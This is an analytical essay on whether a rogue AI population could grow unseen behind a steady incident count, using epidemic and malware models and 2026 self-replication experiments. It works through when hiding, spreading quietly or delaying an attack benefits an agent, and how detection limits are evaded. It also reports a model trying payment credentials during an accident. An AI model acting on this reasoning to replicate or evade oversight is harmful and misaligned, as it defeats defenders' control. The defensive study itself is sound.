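# Low-profile growth by rogue AI: what a steady level of incidents does and does not show

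## What a rogue AI population is and what it means for one to be endemic

A rogue AI agent is an AI system that keeps itself running and acts without any person or organisation able to direct or stop it. The idea is no longer only fiction because AI agents can now break into computers, rent servers and install software, which together are much of what a program needs to spread copies of itself. Nobody has publicly documented an established population of rogue agents on the internet, so any claims about their numbers come from models, scenarios, and comparisons with diseases and computer viruses.

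Suppose, though, that such a population did exist, and that a national cybersecurity agency had been counting its attacks. For a year the count has fluctuated around 100 a week, with no trend. Someone at the agency proposes treating rogue agents as one more kind of cybercrime, a permanent nuisance with its own budget line and no special urgency. This is sensible if the population is as steady as the count. But the population could be growing while the part that defenders see stays steady. In that case the proposal would be a serious mistake, and the agency might not find out until the agents held far more computers and money than anyone had planned for.

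### Counting agents that nobody controls

Most of what the press calls rogue AI does not meet the definition above. Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* used the word for an agent that broke out of a security test in 2026 and attacked the start-up Hugging Face. That agent does not meet the definition because it was part of a test that OpenAI was running and could end.

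A closer match is the "self-sovereign agent" that Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, define as a persistent AI system that acquires its own resources and needs no ongoing human participation. They describe four levels on the way there, and at each level humans lose a way of stopping the agent:

- At Level 1 a human sponsor pays the bills and can revoke the agent's credentials.
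- At Level 2 the agent earns at least what it costs to run, but it still sits on one host, so whoever shuts that host down can disable it however much money it has.
- At Level 3 it copies itself across hosts, and its line survives as long as new copies appear faster than defenders take old ones down.
- At Level 4 it also rewrites its own methods when platforms change their rules.

An agent becomes rogue in the strict sense at around Level 3. In April 2026, Qu and colleagues saw only limited evidence that agents could support themselves for long. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations.

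The rogue population is all the copies of such agents running at one time, together with the computers and money they hold. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, count active AI systems rather than machines. A controller and the subagents it directs count as one unit, and a copied file of model weights doesn't count until it is running and can itself help to add more units. They also count recruits, which are AI systems that were already running before they joined. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) uses a narrower test for self-replication, which requires the agent to deploy a complete working replica of itself on other machines without human supervision. An investigator who looked only for replicas would miss the recruits.

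A headcount also leaves out wealth. If a thousand agents each triple their savings, the headcount does not change. "Hidden growth" therefore covers any growth of the population or its resources that does not show in the incident count, which is the number of rogue agents or their attacks that defenders find in a given period.

An incident has to go through several steps before it is counted. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, keeps a public monitor of AI incidents. Its entry *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* (2026) bases its label on a press article that mentioned a rogue agent and described the harm. An attack that no journalist reports cannot enter the count this way. A security agency with its own sensors can detect more attacks, but someone still has to notice each one before it is counted.

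The visible fraction is the share of the population that defenders find in a given period. If each incident is the discovery of one agent, the incident count is the population multiplied by the visible fraction. A count of 100 a week could mean 10,000 agents of which defenders find 1% a week, or 100,000 of which they find 0.1%. The visible fraction depends largely on detection limits. A monitor's detection limit is the level of activity below which it cannot tell an agent from ordinary background activity. For example, if a cloud company reviews only accounts that spend more than a certain sum, that sum is the detection limit of its review.

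### How a population can hold steady

Epidemiologists call a disease endemic when it is constantly present at a roughly steady level. The simplest model with such a level is the SIS model, short for susceptible-infected-susceptible. It suits infections that leave no immunity behind. *Deterministic Models in Epidemiology* (2020) gives gonorrhoea as an example, since a patient who recovers can catch it again, and *Epidemics models in Networks* (2025) extends the same reasoning to computer viruses. For rogue agents the model reads:

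dI/dt = bI(1 − I/K) − rI

Here I is the population and dI/dt is how fast it changes. K is the number of usable hosts, meaning computers that an agent could obtain and run on, assuming one agent per host for simplicity. The copying rate b is the number of new copies each agent would make per week if every host were free. The factor 1 − I/K is the share of hosts that are free, so each agent makes fewer copies as the hosts fill up. The removal rate r is the share of agents that disappear each week. Defenders shut some of them down. Others run out of money or lose access to a server, and defenders may never have known about them.

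An endemic equilibrium is a steady population size at which new copies and removals balance. To find it, set dI/dt to zero and divide by I, which leaves b(1 − I/K) = r. Solving for I gives the equilibrium population:

I* = K(1 − r/b)

This is above zero only if b is larger than r, the condition Qu and colleagues set for Level 3. If r is larger, the population dies out.

With 50,000 usable hosts, a copying rate (b) of 0.30 per week and a removal rate (r) of 0.24 per week, r/b is 0.8 and the steady population I* is 50,000 × 0.2, or 10,000 agents. Since 80% of hosts are still free, those agents make 0.30 × 10,000 × 0.8 = 2,400 new copies each week, while 0.24 × 10,000 = 2,400 agents disappear. If defenders find 1% of the population each week, they count 100 agents a week.

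The population returns to this equilibrium after a disturbance. Suppose a bad month pushes it up to 12,000. Fewer hosts are now free, so the agents make 2,736 copies in a week while 2,880 disappear, and the population shrinks by 144. If a police operation instead cuts it to 8,000, the agents make 2,016 copies in a week while 1,920 are removed, and it grows by 96. Close to the equilibrium, the gap shrinks by about 6% a week (the difference between b and r), so it halves in roughly 12 weeks. The best argument for the ordinary-cybercrime proposal is that the population returns to equilibrium without anyone declaring an emergency.

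Although the equilibrium is stable, its level is sensitive to the removal rate. If the removal rate falls from 0.24 to 0.21, the equilibrium rises from 10,000 to 15,000. If defenders raise the rate to 0.30, the equilibrium disappears. For a population to settle at just 1% of the usable hosts, the removal rate has to be 99% of the copying rate, which seems an unlikely coincidence.

*Epidemics and immunization in scale-free networks* draws on computer virus records from February 1996 to March 2000 and reports that viruses causing a significant outbreak usually settled into a steady state at persistently low levels. On the plain SIS model, every one of those viruses would have needed a spreading rate almost exactly at the threshold for survival. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani (2000), in *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks*, avoided this coincidence by running the SIS model on a network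 in which a few machines have a very large number of connections. In a large enough network of this kind, the threshold disappears, and the steady share of infected machines falls off as exp(−C/λ), where λ is the rate of spread relative to recovery and C is a constant. A slow virus then persists at a low level without fine tuning. Self-copying software has therefore held steady at low levels before, which gives a defender a precedent for proposing the same for rogue agents.

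A flat count can also come from a population that cannot sustain itself. If the removal rate r exceeds the copying rate b, but s new agents escape from laboratories or careless users each week, the population settles near s/(r − b) while hosts are plentiful. For example, six escapes a week would keep about 100 agents in circulation if the weekly rates per agent were 0.30 for removal and 0.24 for copying. The remedy in that case is to stop the escapes, since the population would die out without them.

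Some points of balance are unstable. In Crawley and Tanaka's model, agents work together on break-ins, so a larger group succeeds more often. New units and losses balance at a critical size, about 463 units in their worked illustration. A smaller population declines and a larger one grows. A second version, in which crowding eventually hampers cooperation, has two points of balance, at about 761 and 2,610. Populations between those sizes grow and all others decline, so 2,610 is a self-correcting equilibrium like I*, and a population below 761 collapses. Crawley and Tanaka describe this as a toy theory of something nobody has yet observed. Still, a population is unlikely to stay at an unstable balance for a whole year, so twelve flat months favour the self-correcting kind, provided the visible fraction has not changed.

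No one has measured an endemic state among any kind of AI agent. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) uses epidemic terms for unsafe behaviour that passes between agents through messages and shared files, and it labels the final state in its diagram as schematic.

### What changes when the agent can choose

The SIS calculation assumes that b and r are fixed numbers. That is a fair simplification for gonorrhoea, because a bacterium cannot decide to infect fewer people when clinics become more watchful. But a capable AI agent could perhaps copy itself less often and do less that attracts attention, which would lower b, r and the visible fraction together. A low-profile strategy is one that deliberately accepts slower growth in exchange for a lower chance of being found.

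Invented figures show how much this could matter. Suppose that agents at the equilibrium of 10,000 cut their copying rate from 0.30 to 0.10 per week, and that this lowers their removal rate from 0.24 to 0.05. With plentiful hosts, they would grow at 5% a week instead of 6%, but their equilibrium would rise to 50,000 × (1 − 0.5), or 25,000. The population would climb again, reaching 20,000 in about 36 weeks. If the visible fraction fell from 1% to 0.5% in step with this growth, the agency would count 100 incidents a week throughout, even though the population had doubled.

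The general argument against reading a flat count as a sign of balance has four steps:

1. A capable agent can affect how visible it is.
2. It may gain by staying unseen.
3. A flat incident count then follows from hidden growth as well as from balance.
4. So a flat count, taken alone, tells a defender little about which of the two holds.

The argument does not show that hidden growth is happening. It would also fail if agents were bad at hiding or had little to gain from it, and those questions about how AI systems behave can't be settled with equations. How little "little" means in the last step depends on how likely each state of affairs is to produce a count as flat as the one observed.

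Defenders already expect concealment. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, lists hiding errors and acquiring resources without authorisation among its warning signs. But defenders can treat concealment as a warning only if they detect it. The LessWrong post *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* recounts a role-playing exercise in Washington in which an AI went conspicuously rogue and the players shut it down by unplugging all the servers worldwide. This took a few months, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. The players largely agreed that it would find a quiet way to expand. They were judging an imagined superintelligence, so their agreement is evidence only of what informed people find plausible.

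### A scenario with a ceiling

The most detailed public picture of a growing rogue population is a fictional scenario, *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* (Ånestrand, 2025), which branches off from *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid AI progress. In it, a developer openly releases a sufficiently capable model in mid-2026, and people send out copies to earn money or carry out attacks. Some of these copies still obey instructions and send income to their owners, but they count as rogue because they operate beyond anyone's control. About 100,000 instances are running by November 2026. The number reaches roughly 1 million in early 2027, after a stronger model leaks and replaces most of the older agents, and 1.7 million by mid-2027.

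Ånestrand expects growth to end in "saturation", a point where bottlenecks make further increases difficult. In the SIS model this corresponds to the approach to I*. One bottleneck is computing power. In a comment on the LessWrong copy of the scenario, Ånestrand reckoned that the stronger model needs too much of it for the rogue population to exceed a few million instances, a limit that roughly corresponds to K.

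Governments in the scenario pursue the most harmful agents first, and many of those fail to conceal their activities and get shut down. Ånestrand gives this as part of the reason that only 3% of agents have destructive goals. Such enforcement would leave the quieter agents running, so the share of agents that are visible could fall even if none planned to hide.

All of these figures are a scenario writer's estimates, offered to start a debate, not data. November 2026 has passed without any public report of a rogue population of any size. A population of 100,000, with a fifth of it engaged in cyberwarfare as Ånestrand imagined, would have been very hard to miss, so the lack of reports is strong evidence against that part of the timeline, though much weaker evidence against the existence of a few hundred agents that had reason to avoid notice.

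## Judging whether a capable rogue agent would keep a low profile

An agent that grows quickly has to rent more servers, break into more computers and move more money each week, which gives defenders more to notice. The same trade-off applies to ordinary malware. Khouzani and Sarkar point out in *Maximum Damage Battery Depletion Attack in Mobile Sensor Networks* that a program that contacts more machines spreads faster but is easier to detect, which lets defenders respond more effectively. Whether keeping a low profile makes sense therefore depends on how much safety an agent gains from each week of delay.

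### Growth speed against the risk of removal

Suppose an agent wants to double its resources ten times, a roughly thousandfold increase. It can grow fast, doubling every week, with a 10% chance each week that defenders find it and take everything it has. Or it can grow slowly, doubling every eight weeks, with a 0.5% weekly chance of the same loss. The fast agent needs 10 weeks and has a 0.90^10, or 35%, chance of reaching its goal. The slow agent needs 80 weeks and has a 0.995^80, or 67%, chance. On these invented figures, growing slowly nearly doubles the agent's chance of success.

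Now add a risk that the agent runs however it behaves. A software patch might close the hole it depends on, a rival AI might take its machines, or it might become too outdated to pay for its own servers. The slow agent is exposed to this shared risk for eight times as long:

| Shared risk per week | Fast agent succeeds | Slow agent succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 67% |
| 0.9% | 32% | 32% |
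| 2% | 28% | 13% |

Growing fast becomes the safer plan once the shared risk exceeds about 0.9% a week. For each doubling, the fast agent faces a 10% risk of discovery and the slow agent about 4% (eight weeks at 0.5%). Growing slowly lowers this risk by about 6 percentage points per doubling but adds seven weeks of shared risk, so the two plans are equally risky when the shared risk is roughly 6/7 of a percent, or 0.9%, a week.

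So hiding is worthwhile only when an agent loses little by waiting. A shared risk of 0.9% a week adds up to nearly 40% a year, and nobody has measured the real figure for a rogue agent. A high figure is plausible because AI developers replace their models every few months. But an outdated agent can keep running, and it may be able to switch to a newer model.

The example also assumes that the agent loses everything if it is discovered. If defenders catch copies one at a time, fast growth looks much better. A line of copies that doubles every week but loses 10% of its members still grows 1.8-fold a week, so it becomes a thousand times larger in about 12 weeks, compared with about 85 weeks for the slow line. Once the fast line has a few dozen copies, defenders are very unlikely to catch all of them by chance. A low profile is therefore most useful to an agent that defenders could wipe out all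 at once, for example because all its copies draw on the same account.

### The case for patience

An agent can also hold back its attacks, which are much of what an incident count records. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models an AI that humans can still shut down. In each time step it earns a reward r and faces a probability p of shutdown. At any point it can seize control for a one-off cost C, and the model assumes that it succeeds. The AI values a reward one step later at a fraction γ of its present worth. The two policies are then worth:

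- Never seizing control: r / (1 − γ(1 − p))
- Seizing control at once: −C + γr / (1 − γ)

With γ at 0.99 and p at 1%, never seizing control is worth about 50r, and seizing it at once is worth 99r − C. The AI therefore does better by seizing control unless the cost, C, exceeds about 49 steps' worth of reward. Saklakov argues that acting later is never the best choice in this model, because if seizing control is worthwhile at all, waiting only gives humans more chances to shut the AI down first.

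This follows because nothing in the model gets better with time. Waiting therefore makes sense only for an agent whose prospects improve fast enough to outweigh the risk. Suppose an agent has a 40% chance of winning an open conflict now and runs a 2% risk each week of losing everything. Waiting another week is worthwhile only if it would raise the chance of winning above 40.8%, which is 40% divided by 0.98. An agent still building up its resources might keep improving that quickly for a long time. But once its chance of winning passes 98%, no further improvement can make up for the risk.

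Most arguments for patience depend on the assumption that a rogue agent's prospects improve as it waits. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives a version that starts from reward tampering, in which an AI learns to award itself the signal that its training taught it to seek. Such an AI would expect humans to shut it down if they found out, so it would wait until it had a workable plan for taking over and behave well in the meantime to avoid suspicion.

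In *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy goes further, arguing that an AI with no natural lifespan could treat decades as a minor delay. It would use that time to build trust and work its way into power grids, finance and health care until people could no longer resist it. But people would know this AI existed and welcome its help, even though it hid its aims. A rogue agent on stolen or rented servers would have to earn such trust under a false identity. An agent that doesn't age is also still exposed to rivals and patches. At a shared risk of only 0.1% a week, it has about a 35% chance of lasting 20 years, so waiting for decades makes sense only for an agent that faces almost no threats.

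In the Washington role-playing exercise, an escaped AI survived on a few computers and had unusually little to lose by waiting. When the players unplugged the world's servers, they also switched off the AI systems that might have competed with it, which lowered the kind of shared risk described in the ten-doublings example.

Breakout scenarios differ on what an escaped AI would do. In some, it escapes unnoticed and prepares for months, while in another it makes demands of the US president within days. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* considers it plausible that Agent-4, the misaligned system in *AI 2027*, would not "go down without a fight". These scenarios are evidence only of what their writers find believable. They are also compatible with one another, since an agent that expects to be shut down tomorrow has nothing to gain from a slow plan.

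### Spreading first and striking later

Researchers have worked out optimal timing for ordinary malware, where the choices are simple enough for exact results. Khouzani, Sarkar and Altman (2010), in *Maximum Damage Malware Attack in Mobile Wireless Networks*, consider a worm, a program that copies itself from device to device. Security patches cure infected devices and protect healthy ones. The worm can also destroy the device it runs on. This counts as damage but stops the device from infecting others, whereas if the worm waits, the device can keep spreading it but may be patched before it is destroyed.

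The attacker chooses how fast to destroy devices at each moment, so as to maximise the total damage by a deadline T:

J = κD(T) + ∫₀ᵀ f(I(t)) dt

Here D(T) is the share of devices destroyed by the deadline and κ is how much the attacker values destroying them. I(t) is the share infected at time t, and f gives the damage that infected devices do while they still work, for instance by spying on traffic.

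Khouzani and colleagues proved that the worm's best policy changes at most once. The worm destroys nothing until some time t₁, then destroys devices as fast as it can. In some networks t₁ is zero, so the worm should start destroying devices immediately. In their numerical runs, faster patching made t₁ earlier, because the attacker loses every device that is cured. The proof assumes a network with infinitely many devices. The mathematics in *Mean field for Markov Decision Processes* (2010) extends it to finite networks, where the same policy approaches the best possible as the number of devices grows.

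So the best attack often spreads first and strikes later. A defender who counted only destroyed devices would record nothing until t₁, however many devices the worm had infected. But the worm does not spread quietly. When Khouzani and colleagues let it control its spreading effort, that effort was highest at the start and fell later. Spreading faster drains batteries in their model but does not attract more patches, so the worm gains nothing from avoiding notice. The result supports hidden preparation for an attack, but it doesn't show that an attacker would accept slower growth to avoid notice.

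Eshghi, Sarkar and Venkatesh (2015), in *Visibility-Aware Optimal Contagion of Malware Epidemics*, added the missing cost. Their attacker has two variants of the same malware. One spreads from every machine it infects, and defenders can see the traffic. The other does its damage silently and never spreads further. A small, fixed group of machines under the attacker's control hands out either variant. The attacker maximises

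J = ∫₀ᵀ [f(Z + P) − g(Z)] dt

where Z is the share of machines with the spreading variant, P is the share with the silent one, f is the benefit from all infected machines and g is the penalty for being visible.

Eshghi and colleagues proved that the attacker's best plan is to hand out only the spreading variant until a certain time and only the silent variant afterwards. A spreading copy made near the deadline is just as visible as one made early but has hardly any time left to multiply. The switch can come at time zero, in which case the attacker is quiet throughout. The pattern also holds when the attacker can silence spreading copies that are already out, and when defenders restrict contact between machines as they see more suspicious traffic.

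If rogue agents behaved like this, many hidden populations would start out noisy, and defenders would have their best chance of catching them then. Later growth would be slow as well as quiet, because silent copies do not reproduce. Once the attacker has silenced the spreading copies, new infections come only from the original group and can't compound. Both conclusions depend on a simplified choice between two variants, neither of which can copy itself quietly at a low rate, as an AI agent perhaps could. The model also gives defenders no patches and makes silent copies perfectly invisible, which exaggerates how safe it is to go quiet.

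### Reasons to hurry

Turchin's post *Contradictory tasks of rogue AI* argues that an escaped AI would need to hide, improve itself and accumulate resources, and that these tasks conflict. Large training runs would make it easier to notice, but without them it would have no advantage over other AIs. Gathering money, computers and allies would also attract attention and take effort away from self-improvement. The AI could do these tasks in turn, but it would then take longer than a competitor with open access to a data centre. Turchin grants that the delay wouldn't matter in a static world, but other AI projects keep advancing.

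A commenter replied that large training runs are easy to keep secret, since outsiders know no details of the runs at several well-funded AI companies. Turchin agreed but added that whoever supplies the data centre presumably knows who the customer is. Turchin's point is stronger, because those companies hide the details of their training runs but are publicly known organisations with offices, employees and contracts, and a rogue agent would need a convincing front to pass as one.

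A stronger reply is that the agent may not need to train anything, because it could wait until someone else publishes a better model and then run that. Its abilities would trail those of the leading companies, which matters a great deal if it wants to take over the world but much less if it only wants to survive and save money. Turchin's argument makes a hidden agent that overtakes the best AI systems less plausible, but it doesn't rule out one that stays behind them and grows richer.

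Replacement is another reason to hurry. A model that its developer will retire in ten weeks cannot use an eighty-week plan, and it cannot be sure that its successor will share its goals. Even a poor chance of escape may then look better than none. This reasoning applies fully to a model that is still on its developer's computers. But a rogue agent is by definition beyond its developer's control, and a stolen copy of a model runs just as well after the company has withdrawn the original. The prospect of replacement should therefore lead models to escape hastily, but an agent that survives a hasty escape can then slow down, unless stronger rivals arrive to hunt it.

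### Early warning from incompetent agents

Even if the ideal strategy is to wait, some agents will get the timing wrong. The blogger titotal (2024), in *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, argues that these agents would give everyone else away. (Leeroy Jenkins is a video-game player, famous from an online clip, who charges into battle before the rest of the team is ready.)

In simulations by titotal, a thousand AIs secretly plan to attack humanity, and each needs 10 years of preparation for a good chance of winning. None of them knows this figure, so each makes its own estimate. The estimates average 10 years, with a standard deviation of 2 years. The AI with the lowest estimate attacks first, and this first attack most often came after about 3.8 years. With only 10 AIs, it came after about 7.5 years and was still almost always too early. With three, the first attacker had sometimes prepared for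 long enough.

The effect comes from the number of separate estimates. Each is as likely to be too low as too high, so the chance that none is too low is one in eight for three AIs and one in 1,024 for ten. In another version, titotal had developers release AIs one after another over five years. The early AIs needed the longest to prepare and made the worst estimates. Half of the first attacks then came within 1.7 years, and the typical first attacker struck 7.6 years before it was ready.

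titotal stresses that these are toy models, and they depend on the guesses being independent. titotal expects a chaotic mix of AIs from very different training processes. But a rogue population might instead be a thousand copies of one model, which would tend to make the same mistakes. The copies could count as one guess or a handful, and the chance of an early warning would then be much lower than with a thousand independent guesses.

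titotal also found a setting in which the careful AIs win. If releases are spread over 50 years, and the preparation time falls from 100 years for the first AI to one year for the last, then late and accurate AIs can strike before the early optimists are finished. When the first AI needed only 70 years, the first attack was premature again.

*Will there be warning shots?*, from the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on the dangers of superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a disaster that leaves people able to respond almost has to come from an AI much less intelligent than the one to worry about. titotal largely agrees, but thinks that several failed attacks would frighten governments into strict limits on AI before a competent attacker existed. Yudkowsky and Soares advise against waiting for a clear warning that may never come.

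Titotal's argument makes it very likely that the agency would notice incompetent agents if there were many of them. It doesn't rule out a patient agent that causes no recorded incidents. A steady supply of careless agents could account for all 100 weekly incidents while a careful one grows unseen.

However, the careless agents would make waiting riskier for the careful one, because each failed attack could prompt defenders to tighten security everywhere. titotal suggests that one attack might trigger several more, as other AIs expect a crackdown and decide to act before it comes. Some hidden agents might reveal themselves this way, so defenders could learn a good deal from the weeks just after a well-publicised attack.

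### Keeping many copies to one plan

The slow agent in the ten-doublings example ran a 0.5% risk of discovery each week, whatever its size. Keeping the risk that low is much harder with a thousand copies than with one. If one copy's mistake would expose the rest, each copy could make such a mistake no more than about once in 200,000 weeks, or nearly 4,000 years, and few systems of any kind are that reliable.

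The copies could try to police one another, but they would have to communicate to do so. Eshghi and colleagues note that coordinating infected machines makes malware more visible, and that Stuxnet, the worm that sabotaged industrial centrifuges, was discovered after its controls failed and it spread too far. An alliance between different AIs would be even harder to maintain. titotal argues that even a minority of irrational members could undermine trust in any agreement, and that each member might gain a lot by betraying the alliance.

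A population could protect itself by keeping its copies separate, with different money, servers and methods, so that defenders who find one learn nothing about the others. Each discovery would then remove only one copy, and fast growth would beat slow growth, so the population would have less reason to stay hidden. Without that separation, finding one copy would help defenders find others, and a thousand copies would be very hard to keep hidden. Even well-separated copies have some reason to keep a low profile, though, because a highly visible population could provoke a crackdown that hurts them too.

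None of these difficulties applies to a small group. Two or three copies that accumulate money or control of computers could follow one plan with little or no communication, and they have a lot to lose from a single discovery. Given these arguments, a capable agent that chose to hide would most plausibly do so in this form, which a count of copies would miss. How much money or computing such a group could gather before a monitor noticed is a separate calculation.

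### Quiet agents without a strategy

A rogue population can become quiet even if no agent in it plans ahead. Suppose some agents happen to be noisier than others, perhaps because they send more spam or run up larger bills. Defenders remove the noisy ones first, as governments do in Ånestrand's scenario. If copies resemble their parents, a larger share of the next generation will be quiet, much as a bacterial population becomes resistant when an antibiotic kills the vulnerable bacteria.

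In the SIS model, selection can eliminate loud (high-profile) agents entirely. The 10,000 loud agents in the earlier example have a copying rate of 0.30 and a removal rate of 0.24, so their number holds steady when 80% of usable hosts are free. If a few quiet agents with the low-profile rates of 0.10 and 0.05 are added at that point, they increase by 0.10 × 0.8 − 0.05, or 3% a week. As they fill hosts, the free share drops below the 80% that the loud agents need, and the loud agents begin to die out. After several years only quiet agents remain, and their number holds steady at 25,000, with half the hosts free.

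Suppose defenders find 1% of the loud agents each week and 0.4% of the quiet ones. The incident count then starts at 100 a week, falls to about 80 while quiet agents are replacing loud ones, and returns to 100. Over the same period, the population grows to two and a half times its original size. An agency that watched only the count might well conclude that the population had shrunk slightly and then returned to its original size.

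Selection favours the agents that need the fewest free hosts to copy themselves as fast as they are removed. A quiet agent can therefore still lose this contest if it copies too slowly. With a copying rate of only 0.06 and the same removal rate of 0.05, it would need 83% of hosts to be free, and the loud agents would crowd it out. The more effort defenders put into removing only conspicuous agents, the more often selection will favour inconspicuous ones.

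The objections to strategic patience have little force here because selection does not require an agent to forecast when it could win, resist striking early or agree on a plan with its copies. The overconfident attackers that titotal describes would be among the first that defenders removed, leaving a more cautious population. But agents that are quiet for this reason need not be preparing for anything. They might only use up other people's computing power and money.

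Selection requires that agents vary, that copies inherit the differences, and that agents last long enough for the differences to matter. Agents that run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that became popular in early 2026, easily meet the first two conditions. OpenClaw stores an agent's personality and instructions in a few text files totaling about 50 kilobytes, while a large language model, usually running on another company's computers, does the thinking. The agent can reproduce by copying its text files to another server and starting the program there, without copying the model, whose files can take up about a terabyte. Writers on AI safety call agents that spread this way personality self-replicators.

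These agents can edit their own text files, and their copies inherit the edits, so producing variants takes almost no effort. They are also inconspicuous from the start, because a server running one looks much like any other web application that sends requests to a language model. They are vulnerable because they depend on other people's services. A hosting company can close the server, a payment firm can freeze the funds and a model provider can refuse the requests. But each company must first recognise the agent, and an agent that a model provider cuts off may be able to switch to another model, including an openly published one that no single company can withdraw.

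## Checking what AI systems have done so far

To grow unseen for months, a rogue agent would have to copy itself and keep itself running, avoid detection, and have a goal that made hiding worthwhile. Experiments and accidents in 2026 provide evidence on each requirement. Almost all of it comes from AI systems working on assigned tasks inside a company or laboratory, so it shows what such systems can do and tend to do, but is weaker evidence of how an agent would behave once nobody controlled it.

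### Copying onto servers

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, published by the research group Palisade in May 2026, describes the best-known replication test. An agent on one computer has to find a flaw in a web application on another, break in, and set up a working language model there with a copy of its own instructions and supporting software. The openly published model Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 33% of attempts while running on a single data-centre chip, and a larger Qwen model succeeded in 6–19%. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% and GPT-5.4 in 33%, but both installed a Qwen model instead of themselves.

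According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, the best success rate at this rose from 6% to 81% in a year. In one run, Qwen3.6-27B moved from the United States to Canada, Finland and India, leaving a working copy in each country. Each successful hop took about 50 minutes.

Qwen's 33% success rate is the more relevant figure for a population that has to reproduce itself. That rate is no great obstacle to growth, because an agent that can keep trying needs about three attempts per copy.

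The main weakness of Palisade's experiment is its assumption that the next target is as easy as the last. Palisade told the models to replicate and gave them targets with deliberately planted flaws. Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, compared many such test environments to "soft jelly". He added that sending 100 gigabytes across a company's network for every new host would be very noticeable. Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* made the same objection, and one of them worried more about human attackers who use AI. The objection is a good one against agents that carry a large model with them, but it has little force against OpenClaw agents, which can move without copying the model.

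A worm that other researchers described in June 2026 is harder to cut off than such an agent, because it runs on computing power stolen from the machines it infects and needs no commercial AI provider. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, gives its success rates as about 80% for finding weaknesses, 53% for exploiting them and 88% for copying itself afterwards, or roughly 37% for the whole sequence. The last step was easier because the researchers had supplied ready-made tools for it.

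### Copying onto cheap devices

On October 12, 2026, Anthropic published a study of whether AI models could spread across household devices, taking their weights with them. These devices are cheap, numerous and often badly protected, while servers that can run a good model are expensive and their owners have reason to watch them.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* describes three experiments, which are easy to run together:

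- A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, set up the software for running a language model on eight of nine types of hardware.
- Anthropic's researchers split a medium-sized model, Gemma4-26B-A4B, across 15 Android TV boxes costing about $55 each. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second, or about one word every three or four seconds.
- An agent tried to spread through a network of eight simulated Android devices. GLM-5.2, a very large open model, reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other.

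In the third experiment, GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model on each device instead of copying itself, because it is over a terabyte in size. No other open model in the test completed the sequence without GLM-5.2's help. Anthropic had also left the devices' access port without authentication. Its researchers, quoted in La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026), therefore treat the result as an upper limit on real-world success.

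So far, the only models that can manage the whole sequence are too large to fit on the devices. Anthropic projected that models of around 30 billion parameters would be capable enough by the end of 2026. It based this on the past trend in a general index of AI capability, which is a reasonable way to guess at a date but does not test whether a model of that size can replicate.

NDTV's *Could AI Infect Your Smart TV?* quotes the researchers as expecting this kind of replicator to be slow, with a doubling time of days. An ordinary worm can infect tens of thousands of machines in minutes. At the speed of the TV boxes, the replicator would take an estimated 28–51 hours just to set up on a new host with Qwen3.5-9B, and 71–150 hours with Gemma.

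But survival depends on how fast a population copies itself relative to how fast it is removed. One precedent for removal is Mirai, a botnet (a network of hijacked devices) that spread through household electronics. NDTV reports that quarantine by internet providers cleared 92% of infections in 14 days, compared with 74% when nobody notified the customers. If infections disappear at a constant rate, these figures correspond to removal rates of about 1.26 and 0.67 a week. In the SIS model, with plenty of free hosts, a population survives only if its copying rate is higher than its removal rate. Before counting removals, it would have to double in less than about four days to survive the quarantine, and in about a week or less to survive without one. "A doubling time of days" could be above or below either threshold. The quarantine figure also depends on providers being able to recognise an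 infected home, and nobody knows how well they would recognise one infected by rogue AI.

Anthropic also estimated what a botnet the size of Kimwolf could do. Kimwolf infected more than two million devices, mostly Android TV boxes. If every 15 of them ran one copy of Gemma, the botnet would hold about 133,000 copies. Their total output would equal that of only about 40 H100s, a type of data-centre chip, or one chip for every 50,000 boxes. Actual output would be lower, because the 15 test boxes shared a local network and boxes in different homes would communicate more slowly.

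Tom's Hardware finds the total unimpressive and calculates that infecting two million devices would take about 6,300 years of agents' work. That figure makes the job look slower than it is, because every new copy shares the work. A population that doubled every three days, with no removals, would grow from one device to two million in about nine weeks. The comparison with 40 chips is the stronger criticism. It also shows that a headcount can badly mislead a defender, since a single agent renting 40 chips could do about as much work as the 133,000.

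### Keeping going without help

None of these experiments required an agent to support itself for long. An agent doesn't have to pay for stolen hardware, but it needs money or a convincing identity to get a rented server, a phone number or a bank account. There is little public evidence on whether agents can obtain either. In one of the accidents that Anthropic investigated, Claude Mythos 5 needed a phone number to register an email address. It tried to use payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency, failed to pay, and ended up with a free email account instead. This was resourceful, but far short of earning enough money to support itself.

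In May, Wiblin (2026) discussed a stress test in which David Rein of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, looked for ways models could go rogue inside Anthropic. Rein found serious weaknesses in the company's monitoring, but he found the models "comically bad" at key parts of going rogue. The International AI Safety Report, an expert review backed by many governments, had judged in February 2026 that long autonomous operation was not yet feasible.

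Both judgements are now old. Each run in Anthropic's accidents involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, and in July hundreds of OpenAI's agents kept up a joint project for several days. One of Anthropic's accidents happened in January, before the International AI Safety Report appeared, but nobody knew about it until August. The evidence of sustained activity has moved from hours to days, but no public experiment has shown AI systems running for months without any human support.

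### Escaping notice without trying to

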